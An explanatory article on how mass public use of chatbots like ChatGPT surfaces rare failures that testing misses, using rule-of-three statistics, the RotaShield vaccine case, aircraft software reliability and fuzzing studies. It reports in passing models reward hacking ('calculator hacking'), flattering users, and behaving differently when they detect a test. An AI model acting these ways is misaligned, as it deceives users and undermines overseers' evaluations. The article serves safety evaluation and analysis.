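# Public use at scale as a way of finding rare AI failures

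## Why would public use find AI failures that testing misses?

AI companies look for faults in their systems before release, but they keep finding more once the public starts to use them. Some developers argue that this is unavoidable because certain failures are so rare, or depend on such unusual requests, that only use by very large numbers of people will expose them. The argument often comes up in discussions of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also underlies OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually stronger systems and using what happens with each one to make the next one safer.

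Public use could expose failures that testing misses in large part because it involves far more prompts. A developer might test a new model on a 3,000-prompt evaluation set, which is a fixed list of prompts with a way of scoring the answers. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of user research. At that rate, ChatGPT receives 3,000 messages in about a tenth of a second.

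The daily number of messages has probably risen since. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That figure may count some people twice. Radar Digital explained in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* that a 2025 study described a method that counts each account separately and distinguishes logged-out visitors by their browser cookies, so someone with two accounts can count as two people. Double counting doesn't change the number of messages, but it means that fewer people send them than the user count suggests.

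### The basic terms

A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can go wrong, whether it happens once or a million times. One example is "calculator hacking", which OpenAI's researchers found in the model GPT-5.1. They classed it as reward hacking, which means that a model has learned to get credit in training without doing the task properly.

A *use* is one chance for a failure. It can be a message, a conversation or an agent run, in which a model works through a task by itself over many steps. The choice of unit matters because an agent run that lasts for days has far more opportunities to go wrong than a single reply.

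The *failure rate*, *p*, is the probability that one use from a stated population shows a given failure mode. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured calculator hacking at 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses from a later model, GPT-5.4, so *p* is about 0.00035, or one response in 2,800. The population is ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI learn from their data, excluding business accounts, the programming tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The rate could be quite different in these excluded uses.

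The *input distribution* is the mix of requests and circumstances that a system meets, and how often each occurs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. These topics are so broad that "writing" includes both wedding speeches and letters contesting parking fines, and most requests that specific are uncommon. The *long tail* is the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of use.

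*Internal testing* is everything a developer does before release to find failures. It includes evaluation sets, red-teaming (in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave), use by the developer's own staff, and small trials.

### Number and variety

The case for public use rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that more uses catch rarer failures, and the second is that more varied users try inputs that testers do not think of.

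Public use can expose failures that testing misses partly because it involves far more messages. If a failure affects one message in a million, regardless of topic, a service that answers 2.5 billion messages a day will produce it about 2,500 times a day. A run of 3,000 test prompts will almost certainly not produce it, however well the prompts are chosen. Even calculator hacking, which is common by comparison, would appear only about once in 3,000 prompts sampled from the traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, and a tester could easily dismiss one odd answer as a fluke.

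Variety matters for a different sort of failure, one that is rare overall but frequent for the few people who trigger it. For example, a model might give dangerous advice whenever someone refers to a certain medicine by a brand name that pharmacies use in only one country. Testers could run a billion prompts without finding this failure if no prompt included the name, though a single prompt that did would reveal it. Public use helps because some users know the brand name.

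The number and variety of inputs a model receives can grow separately. A developer can use software to send a model ten million rewordings of the same few questions, which adds very little variety. A trial with two hundred people from forty countries has more variety but far fewer inputs, and would still be likely to miss a one-in-a-million failure.

There is good evidence that ChatGPT's users are varied, though most of it comes from OpenAI itself. According to the company's *From asking to doing* (2026), messages that involve images or other media make up 7.8% of the worldwide total but more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. An analysis that OpenAI published in June 2026 found that six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried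 and were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start. Testers would therefore have to anticipate a wide and changing mix of requests, but usage figures cannot show how many extra failures that mix exposes.

Williams and colleagues add two criticisms of ordinary tests. Developers often choose prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are a poor guide to how often that behaviour will happen in normal use. Models also sometimes detect signs that a prompt is a test and respond differently, which can distort the results in either direction. Real prompts, such as a request for help with a tax return, contain few of these signs.

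### From occurrence to discovery

A developer learns of a failure mode only if the failure occurs, someone or something notices it, and the developer recognises a pattern in the reports and traces it to a cause. A large volume of use is therefore not enough on its own.

A particular failure occurs only when a chatbot gets an input that can trigger it, and often it doesn't occur even then. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth.

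Failures in public use can be hard to notice. People ask chatbots questions because they do not know the answers, so they are badly placed to spot wrong ones. Some failures even please users, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Automated checks can catch failures that users miss, but only if someone has built a check sensitive to that kind of failure. Williams and colleagues similarly treat coverage as depending partly on sample size and partly on auditing, meaning a method good enough to find the misbehaviour in the sample.

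The developer then has to trace each complaint to its cause, which could be a fault in the model, in the standing instructions it attaches to every conversation, or in a search tool that the model called. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than when the next model replaced it, although changes to the standing instructions complicate that comparison. A burst of complaints in the week after a launch is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused them.

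Having many users makes a rare failure more likely to occur and helps the developer collect enough similar cases to see a pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that one occurrence in a thousand leads to a report. A failure that happens 2,500 times a day then produces two or three reports daily. On a service with a thousandth of the traffic, the developer would wait more than a year for one. If nobody can recognise the failure when it happens, neither service will get any reports, however many users it has.

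### The developers' case

OpenAI has made this argument several times and has changed it over time. In June 2020, the company opened its API, which lets outside programmers build products on its models. Looking back on the first two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most", and that it could not have gained such insights without real-world deployment.

In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but still did not expect to predict every way people would use or abuse the technology. It therefore chose to release new systems gradually to a steadily broadening group, with safeguards in place, and to adjust them in response to the misuse it saw. This argument is about the variety of public use, and the surprises it refers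 to are mostly things that people do.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added an argument based on how AI progresses. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for the broadly capable AI it aims to build, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, everyday experience with weaker systems would teach developers little about AGI, and they should treat even weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI says this is why it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which each one is practice for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

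The argument depends heavily on continuity between models. If the next model can fail in ways that the present one cannot, a billion conversations with the present one will not reveal those failures. OpenAI partly accepts this. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive, and it foresees cases in which it would limit a risky model to trusted users or a constrained setting.

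OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) makes the newest version of this argument. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," the company wrote, so developers must also monitor models closely and be able to pause them or roll them back. By then, the surprises came from the model's own behavior. OpenAI had built a model to work unaided for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's evaluations had missed. This is good evidence that use exposes failures that tests miss, but much weaker evidence for the value of use by the mass public, because OpenAI found these problems during limited internal use.

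OpenAI also has commercial reasons to release its products. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the launch of ChatGPT mattered chiefly because it set off a surge of spending on language models and brought OpenAI money and attention. The safety argument could still be right, but these commercial reasons justify asking for evidence beyond the company's own account.

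### Who pays for the search

Critics seldom deny that public use turns up failures, but they object that it exposes the public to harm, mostly without its agreement. The *Wall Street Journal* columnist Christopher Mims (2023) wrote in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs* that tech companies were running a massive experiment in which "we are the test subjects". In a passage of the column reproduced on the blog ayjay, the Berkeley psychologist Celeste Kidd compared the practice to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see what happens: "After, you can't take it back". Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after they first encounter a subject, so a chatbot's false answer can keep doing harm after the developer corrects the model.

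OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the phrase "gradual iterative deployment" at the company's 2023 developer conference. *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, an opinion article in The Hill, argued that the phrase meant "not much". An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) called users "unwilling and unwitting guinea pigs" in an experiment that no government supervises, and suggested that the companies' promised reforms were partly for show.

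If one occurrence in a thousand leads to a report, as assumed above, about a thousand people on average will meet the failure before the first report arrives, whether the service has ten thousand users or a billion. The report only arrives sooner on a larger service. At 2,500 occurrences a day, the first report comes within hours, but another 2,500 people meet the failure each day that the developer spends diagnosing and fixing it. That may be acceptable for a clumsy sentence in a draft email, but it is much harder to defend when the failure injures people or takes weeks to fix.

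Mowshowitz takes a position between the two camps. He accepts iterative deployment for present systems, but only if part of its purpose is "to figure out when to stop". He also allows developers more freedom when they keep a model on their own servers, where they can switch it off, than when they publish it for anyone to download. After the July 2026 post, he added that the method works if developers use it to find the underlying problem, and that a developer who only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb".

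The question has become more pressing because developers now keep some of their strongest models for their own staff or for selected customers. That spares the public the harm that the critics describe, but it also removes most of the use that could reveal rare failures. Five thousand people who each send a hundred messages a day produce half a million uses, which is a five-thousandth of ChatGPT's daily load in mid-2025. If most of them are engineers at one company, their requests will also be much more alike than the public's.

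## How rare must a failure be before testing misses it?

A developer who tries *n* prompts before release will probably miss any failure that happens much less often than once in *n* uses. To be 95% sure of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 uses, the developer needs to try about 3,000 prompts, and the same threefold ratio holds for rarer failures. Doctors and engineers used the short calculation behind these results long before chatbots existed.

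### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

If a failure mode has failure rate *p*, one use goes well with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. The probabilities then multiply, so the chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is whatever remains:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

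When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is very nearly e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. The chance therefore depends almost entirely on the product *np*. This product is also the expected count, the average number of failures in *n* uses, because each use adds *p* failures on average.

At the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for calculator hacking, a test of 3,000 prompts sampled from the same traffic would contain 1.06 cases on average and have a 65% chance of containing at least one. For a failure that affects one message in a million, the average would be 0.003 cases and the chance 0.3%.

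A thousand tries have only a 63% chance of revealing a one-in-a-thousand failure. They produce one such failure on average, but some sets of a thousand tries contain two or more and others contain none.

### What a clean test rules out

A developer who sees no failures in *n* uses can estimate how high the true failure rate *p* could be by finding the rate at which *n* uses would produce no failures only 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

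Statisticians call this the *rule of three* and call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty tests of that size would produce no failures. This is slightly different from a 95% probability that the rate is lower, which would also depend on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

The rule also gives the number of uses needed to find a failure. If a failure has probability *p* per use, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/*p* uses, or three million for a one-in-a-million failure. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/*p* uses.

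*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%. Drug regulators apply the rule to side effects found after release. According to the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise estimating the frequency of such an effect from the size of the trials that missed it, not from the number of reports. The review warns that this estimate can be higher than the true rate, as expected of an upper bound.

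The table applies the formula to tests and services of different sizes.

| Uses (*n*) | Rarest failure with an even chance of appearing | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing at least five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 109 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 1,090 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.44 million | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 109,000 |
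| 1 billion | 1 in 1.44 billion | 1 in 333 million | 1 in 109 million |

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and then releases a service that handles a billion uses, as ChatGPT did about every ten hours in mid-2025. The test will more likely than not miss any failure rarer than 1 in 14,400, while the service will almost certainly produce any failure more common than 1 in 333 million. Testing will probably miss a failure whose rate falls between these two, but deployment will probably produce it. For example, a one-in-a-million failure has a 1% chance of appearing in the test and will occur about a thousand times in the service.

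Testing with ten times as many prompts would still leave a wide range of failure rates that testing would probably miss but public use would probably reveal. The highest rate in that range would be about 2,300 times the lowest, down from about 23,000 times. The lowest rate keeps falling as people send more messages. A failure that happens once in ten billion messages has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first billion, but at ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic it would have a 95% chance of appearing within twelve days.

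### Why one sighting is seldom enough

A tester usually needs several cases of a failure to see what they have in common, since one strange answer is easy to dismiss as a fluke. If five cases are enough, a 95% chance of seeing at least five requires about 9.2/*p* uses, roughly three times as many as a 95% chance of seeing one. With 5/*p* uses, the expected count is five, but the actual count varies, and the chance of seeing five or more is only 56%.

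A developer needs about 9.2 million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least five times. ChatGPT handled that many messages in about five minutes in mid-2025, while a product that receives 10,000 messages a day would need two and a half years. Even then, the developer would know the failure rate only roughly. Five cases in five million uses are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 430,000.

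These figures assume that the failure is recognisable when it happens. If the same harm also has other causes, the developer has to show that there are more cases than usual, which can take far more exposure. This happened with a vaccine in the late 1990s.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. On 31 August 1998, the Food and Drug Administration licensed Wyeth's RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine on the US market. The vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, a rare condition in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it.

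The trials before release contained a weak sign of the risk of intussusception. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report in *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* that, across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, against 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. Intussusception affects one in 2,000 to 3,000 infants in the first year of life anyway, so a few cases proved little. As a precaution, the package insert listed it as a possible side effect, and health authorities encouraged doctors to report any cases.

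About 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself before it was licensed. Experts later settled on a rate of about one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 infants. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases among the 7,000 was 0.7, and the chance of at least one was about 50%. Nobody could have distinguished a single extra case from the cases that would have happened without the vaccine.

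By 7 July 1999, a national system that collects suspected vaccine reactions had received 15 reports of intussusception since the vaccine's release, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Wyeth estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses. CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination with that many doses, so 15 reports were not alarming in themselves. But CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number could be much higher.

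Early studies could not settle the matter either. Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation, had vaccinated 9,802 infants in northern California, and three of them had developed the condition. Vaccinated infants appeared to have 3.7 times the usual risk in the three weeks after a dose, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.7 to 19 times. An early count in Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, but it was too small to be conclusive. The agreement between the three sources worried CDC enough that it recommended postponing vaccination.

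CDC then ran a study to test the link. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) describes how the study compared more than 400 infants who had developed intussusception with a larger group who had not, in 19 states that had received 80% of the vaccine. CDC's investigations found that the risk rose 20 to 30 times in the two weeks after the first dose. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. By December, doctors and others had reported 99 cases after vaccination, 60 of them within a week of a dose, and one of those 60 children had died.

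The size of the risk remained in dispute for longer. In *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, CDC researchers estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. A team at the National Institutes of Health compared hospital admissions in 20 states and estimated a much lower risk, between 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 31,500. They suggested that the vaccine might have brought forward some cases that would have happened anyway. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) reports that an expert panel found this idea intriguing but unproven, and settled on a risk of about 1 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

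The exact number of infants who received RotaShield is unknown, but Genome Biology (2004) put it at more than 600,000. The dose counts are consistent with this. Peter and Myers give about a million doses and Wyeth estimated 1.5 million, which would mean between 590,000 and 880,000 infants at Kaiser's average of 1.7 doses each. At a rate of one extra case per 10,000 infants, there would have been about 60 extra cases among 600,000 infants, compared with the 0.7 expected among those who received RotaShield before licensing.

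The makers of the next rotavirus vaccines had to look for this harm before release. Merck tested its vaccine, RotaTeq, on about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries over four years. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains the design. Merck planned for at least 60,000 infants and would add groups of 10,000, up to 100,000, if the results were not clear enough. Even with 60,000, the designers expected only eight cases of intussusception within about six weeks of a dose if the vaccine was harmless. They compared the number of cases in the vaccine and placebo groups throughout the trial and set limits at which a safety board could stop it. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk crossed those limits in 85% to 91% of simulations.

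The trial found no increase in risk. Half of the infants, 35,000, had received the vaccine. By the rule of three, a group that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 11,700, which is close to RotaShield's rate. The other new vaccine, Rotarix, passed a trial of similar size.

Studies after release then found a smaller risk. The review *Childhood Intussusception* reports one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants for both vaccines in some high- and middle-income countries. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases among RotaTeq's 35,000 vaccinated trial infants was 0.35 to 0.7, about the same as in the RotaShield trials. Merck's much larger trial had ruled out a risk as high as RotaShield's, and wide use revealed one that was five to ten times lower.

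### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard than a vaccine. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure be unlikely over the combined working life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually take this to mean a failure probability of one in a billion per hour of flight (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000, *Software Reliability and Dependability*). A chatbot failure that affected one message in a billion would have happened two or three times a day on ChatGPT in mid-2025.

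In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the same detection formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to calculate how long it would take to demonstrate such reliability by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight will run for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy until its first failure would therefore take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years.

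They then examined two shortcuts, and neither worked. One was to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output for each input. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so different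 programmers make mistakes in the same places.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance that a program will keep running after a period without failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing has a *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore supports only an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving another billion requires a billion hours without failure.

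The same reasoning applies to a chatbot if one counts uses instead of hours. After 10,000 test prompts without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 uses are also free of failures is one half, and the chance that the next million are is about 1%.

A developer may have good reasons to be more optimistic, such as the record of earlier, similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this, but in their calculations the developer's confidence then comes almost entirely from those reasons. Someone who tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million without failing has to believe something very close to that before the test begins.

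Some complex systems have proved extremely reliable. US telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by operating very many of them.

Faster computers have since removed part of the difficulty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later look back at their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that engineers could now simulate very long periods of testing, which left more doubt about the test set-up and how to decide whether each output is correct. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

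Developers can test a chatbot on many machines at once, so they can easily run three million prompts to look for a one-in-a-million failure. Judging the answers is harder. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms, and a person will have to find the three or so real failures among them.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all assume that uses are independent and that test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. Both assumptions usually fail in practice.

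Test prompts are often variations of one another. Suppose that a set of 10,000 contains 100 groups of near-identical prompts, and that a failure depends only on a prompt's subject. The set then amounts to roughly 100 independent tests. A result with no failures rules out only failure rates above 3%, rather than the 0.03% that the rule of three would give for 10,000 independent tests. Statisticians account for this by replacing *n* with a smaller effective sample size. Real use has the same weakness, since many messages come from the same person or conversation.

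A mismatch between tests and real use can be a worse problem than too few tests, because running more of the same tests doesn't correct it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in operation. They noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. For the medicine with a local brand name, the rule of three would correctly give a tiny upper bound on the failure rate for test prompts without the name, but that bound would be no guide to the risk for people who use the name.

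Developers can sometimes benefit from this mismatch. Red-teamers can find in a hundred tries a failure that would appear once in a million ordinary uses, but to estimate its rate after release, developers must extrapolate from the provoked cases to ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues give a new model the openings of past conversations, which is closer to real use, but the number of conversations they replay still limits how rare a failure they can measure.

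The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, but a chatbot's developer keeps changing the model and its standing instructions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be another long run without failure. On this view, every update to a chatbot restarts the count of failure-free uses. At its mid-2025 traffic, ChatGPT would reach three million messages again in under two minutes. A developer who relied on 10,000 test prompts would have to rerun them all after each change, and would still miss most failures rarer than 1 in 14,400.

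## How many more failures does wider use uncover?

Ten times as much use usually reveals fewer than ten times as many failure modes. If rare modes are about as numerous as common ones, each tenfold increase in use adds the same number of discoveries, and the remaining failures become about ten times less frequent. If rare modes far outnumber common ones, discoveries keep growing quickly, and the frequency of the remaining failures falls slowly. The evidence on which pattern is typical comes from conventional software and mostly supports the second, with some important exceptions.

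### The discovery curve

The chance that *n* uses reveal a failure mode with rate *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A real system has many modes, each with its own rate. Adding up their separate chances gives the average number of distinct modes that appear at least once:

expected modes found = sum over all modes *i* of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*]

If ten failure modes each have a 30% chance of appearing, the expected number of discoveries is three. This holds even if some modes tend to occur together, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

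After a million uses, a one-in-a-million failure mode has a 63% chance of having appeared. A mode ten times as common has a chance above 99.99%, and a mode ten times as rare has a chance of about 10%. In general, *n* uses will reveal nearly every mode much more common than one in *n* and few of those much rarer. The number of modes found therefore depends on how many there are at each level of rarity.

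Three invented systems show how much this matters:

- **Equal rates:** the system has 100 modes, and each affects one use in a million.
- **Even spread:** ten modes have rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, another ten have rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on without end.
- **Steep spread:** the system starts with the same ten modes between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but each further tenfold step in rarity holds about 3.2 times as many modes as the step before.

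The table gives the expected number of failure modes found and the failures per million uses that the unfound modes still cause, assuming the developer fixes each mode as soon as it appears.

| Uses (*n*) | Equal rates | Even spread | Steep spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 found, 99 failures per million left | 23 found, 430 per million left | 77 found, 4,100 per million left |
| 1 million | 63 found, 37 per million left | 43 found, 4.3 per million left | 815 found, 410 per million left |
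| 1 billion | 100 found, none left | 73 found, 0.004 per million left | 26,000 found, 13 per million left |

If all the failure modes have equal rates, discoveries come close together and then stop. With the even spread, the three tenfold increases from a million uses to a billion uncover 30 more modes. On a service with steady traffic, each tenfold increase takes longer than the last, so the developer would find ten modes between day 1 and day 10, ten more by day 100, and ten more by day 1,000.

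The failures that remain under the even spread follow a simple formula. A mode with rate *p* is still unfound after *n* uses with probability of about e^(−*np*), so on average it contributes *p* × e^(−*np*) to the residual failure rate, the combined rate of all the modes not yet found. If each tenfold step in rarity holds *c* modes, the density of modes at rate *p* is *c*/(2.3*p*), where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Multiplying the contribution by the density cancels the *p*. The total over all rates is then

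residual failure rate ≈ *c* / (2.3*n*)

With *c* = 10, the remaining failure rate is about 4 in a million after a million uses and 4 in a billion after a billion. The endless number of rarer modes barely affects this rate, because each one almost never occurs. Modes rarer than one in ten million account for only about a tenth of the failures left after a million uses.

With the steep spread, each tenfold increase in use multiplies the number of modes found by about 3.2, and the residual failure rate falls only with the square root of *n*. A hundred times as much use makes the remaining failures ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer under the even spread. After a billion uses, the steep system still fails about 3,000 times as often as the even one. Its developer would keep learning from each expansion in use, and the public would keep running into failures that nobody had seen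 before.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Developers do not know the rates of the failure modes they have yet to find, so they cannot look up their position in such a table. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from half a hectare of tropical rain forest. They identified 6,144 species and had to estimate how many they had missed.

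The software researcher Marcel Böhme noticed that testing has the same structure. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a test input as a captured animal and a program behaviour as its species. Depending on what a tester wants to study, a species might be a crash, a security hole or a route through the code. Testers can then use statistical tools that ecologists had refined over three decades.

The most useful of these tools is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. To estimate the chance that the next use will show something new, count the modes seen exactly once and divide by the number of uses:

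estimated residual failure rate = modes seen exactly once / *n*

If a developer has logged a million uses and four failure modes have appeared exactly once, the estimated combined rate of the modes not yet found is four in a million. With *n* uses and a rate *pᵢ* for each mode, the expected number of modes seen exactly once is the sum of *n* × *pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1), which is the expected combined rate of the modes still unfound after *n* − 1 uses. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many modes exist or how their rates are distributed.

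The number of modes seen only once can also help a developer tell which kind of system it has. Under the even spread, this number stays at about four, whether the system has handled a million uses or a billion. Under the steep spread, it keeps growing and makes up about half of all the modes found, or 410 of 815 after a million uses. With equal rates, it rises to a peak and then drops to zero.

The developer must leave the system unchanged while counting failures. If the developer fixes a failure mode after its first appearance, that mode cannot appear again, so it stays in the "seen once" count and inflates the estimate.

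If a test run produces no failures, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, and the rule of three is a safer guide. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, suggests counting all distinct behaviours, not just failures. The number of behaviours seen once, divided by *n*, estimates the chance that the next test will produce a new behaviour. A first failure would be a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing one on the next test can be no higher than the chance of seeing any new behaviour.

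Some engineers doubted that tested behaviour could be used in this way to predict untested behaviour. A bridge responds smoothly to load, so a few measurements support predictions about other loads, but changing one character can send a program down a different path. Böhme replied that these estimates do not assume smoothness, and that typical programs do not resemble critics' contrived examples, in which a disastrous branch has almost no chance of running.

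Böhme also tested the idea on six open-source programs that matter for security, running a tool called AFL on them for a combined 8.2 months. AFL is a *fuzzer*, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for problems. He checked estimates of how complete the testing was and of the chance of a new discovery, along with a forecast of future discoveries. All three had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing went on. The test was demanding in one respect, because AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its samples are not independent. But six programs are a small sample, and Böhme called the study preliminary.

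The forecasts are also much more accurate at short range than at long range. A standard formula estimates the number of unseen species as *f₁*²/(2*f₂*), where *f₁* is the number seen once and *f₂* the number seen twice. In the even spread with *c* = 10, the expected counts are about 4.3 and 2.2, so the formula gives about four unseen modes, although there are infinitely many. The forecasting formula that uses this estimate predicts 2.7 new modes if use doubles, close to the true average of 3.0, but only 4.3 if use grows tenfold, when the true average is 10. A developer could thus use a small trial to forecast how many new modes a slightly larger trial will uncover, but not how many will appear when hundreds of millions of people use the system.

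### More machines, few new bugs

With fuzzers, researchers can watch bug discovery slow down over very large numbers of inputs. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reported that Google had run fuzzers continuously on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome alone. Böhme and Falk asked how many more bugs a tester would find with more machines.

Researchers ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on nearly 300 open-source programs and collected over four CPU-years of data. They measured crashes, known security holes and several kinds of code coverage, meaning how much of a program the inputs had exercised. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries. In the largest group, which had 263 programs, a straight line fitted to discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 98%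 of the variation. So to keep adding the same number of new bugs within a fixed time, a tester has to keep doubling the number of machines.

They illustrate this with an imaginary case. Suppose Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five new critical ones. After Google fixes these, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more.

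Using more machines finds the same bugs again much faster. Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines would take under a minute to reach the crashes that one machine had reached in nearly six hours. They took the records of existing runs and divided every time by 512, assuming that machines share their finds instantly and without overhead. The speedup therefore follows largely from the method.

The experiments provide limited evidence about new discoveries. The 263-program result covers only one to eight machines, less than a tenfold increase, and a mildly steep spread could look like a straight line over so short a range. The results for known security holes cover up to 256 machines, but they come from only 25 programs with one known hole each. Böhme and Falk also removed the starting inputs that the projects supplied, because discovery often stopped almost immediately when they were included.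 The experiments therefore show the early part of the curve for programs tested from scratch.

Some programs didn't fit the pattern. For three of the six that AFL tested, discoveries grew even more slowly than a fixed number per doubling. By one measure, 64 machines covered no more of the network tool Wireshark's code in 45 minutes than eight did. With libxml2, which reads XML files, discovery suddenly sped up. Böhme and Falk continued that run for three months and found two stretches of steady progress, the second steeper than the first.

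Böhme and Falk explain the general pattern by the spread of rates. They simulated 1,000 bugs, drawing each one's rate so that every doubling in rarity held about the same number of bugs, 31 on average. This is the even spread, with *c* of about 104. New discoveries rose in a nearly straight line with each doubling of machines. The law fails if all bugs are equally likely. They said the simulation was not a proof, and it could not be one because they chose the spread that produces the result. It shows that an even spread would explain what they measured.

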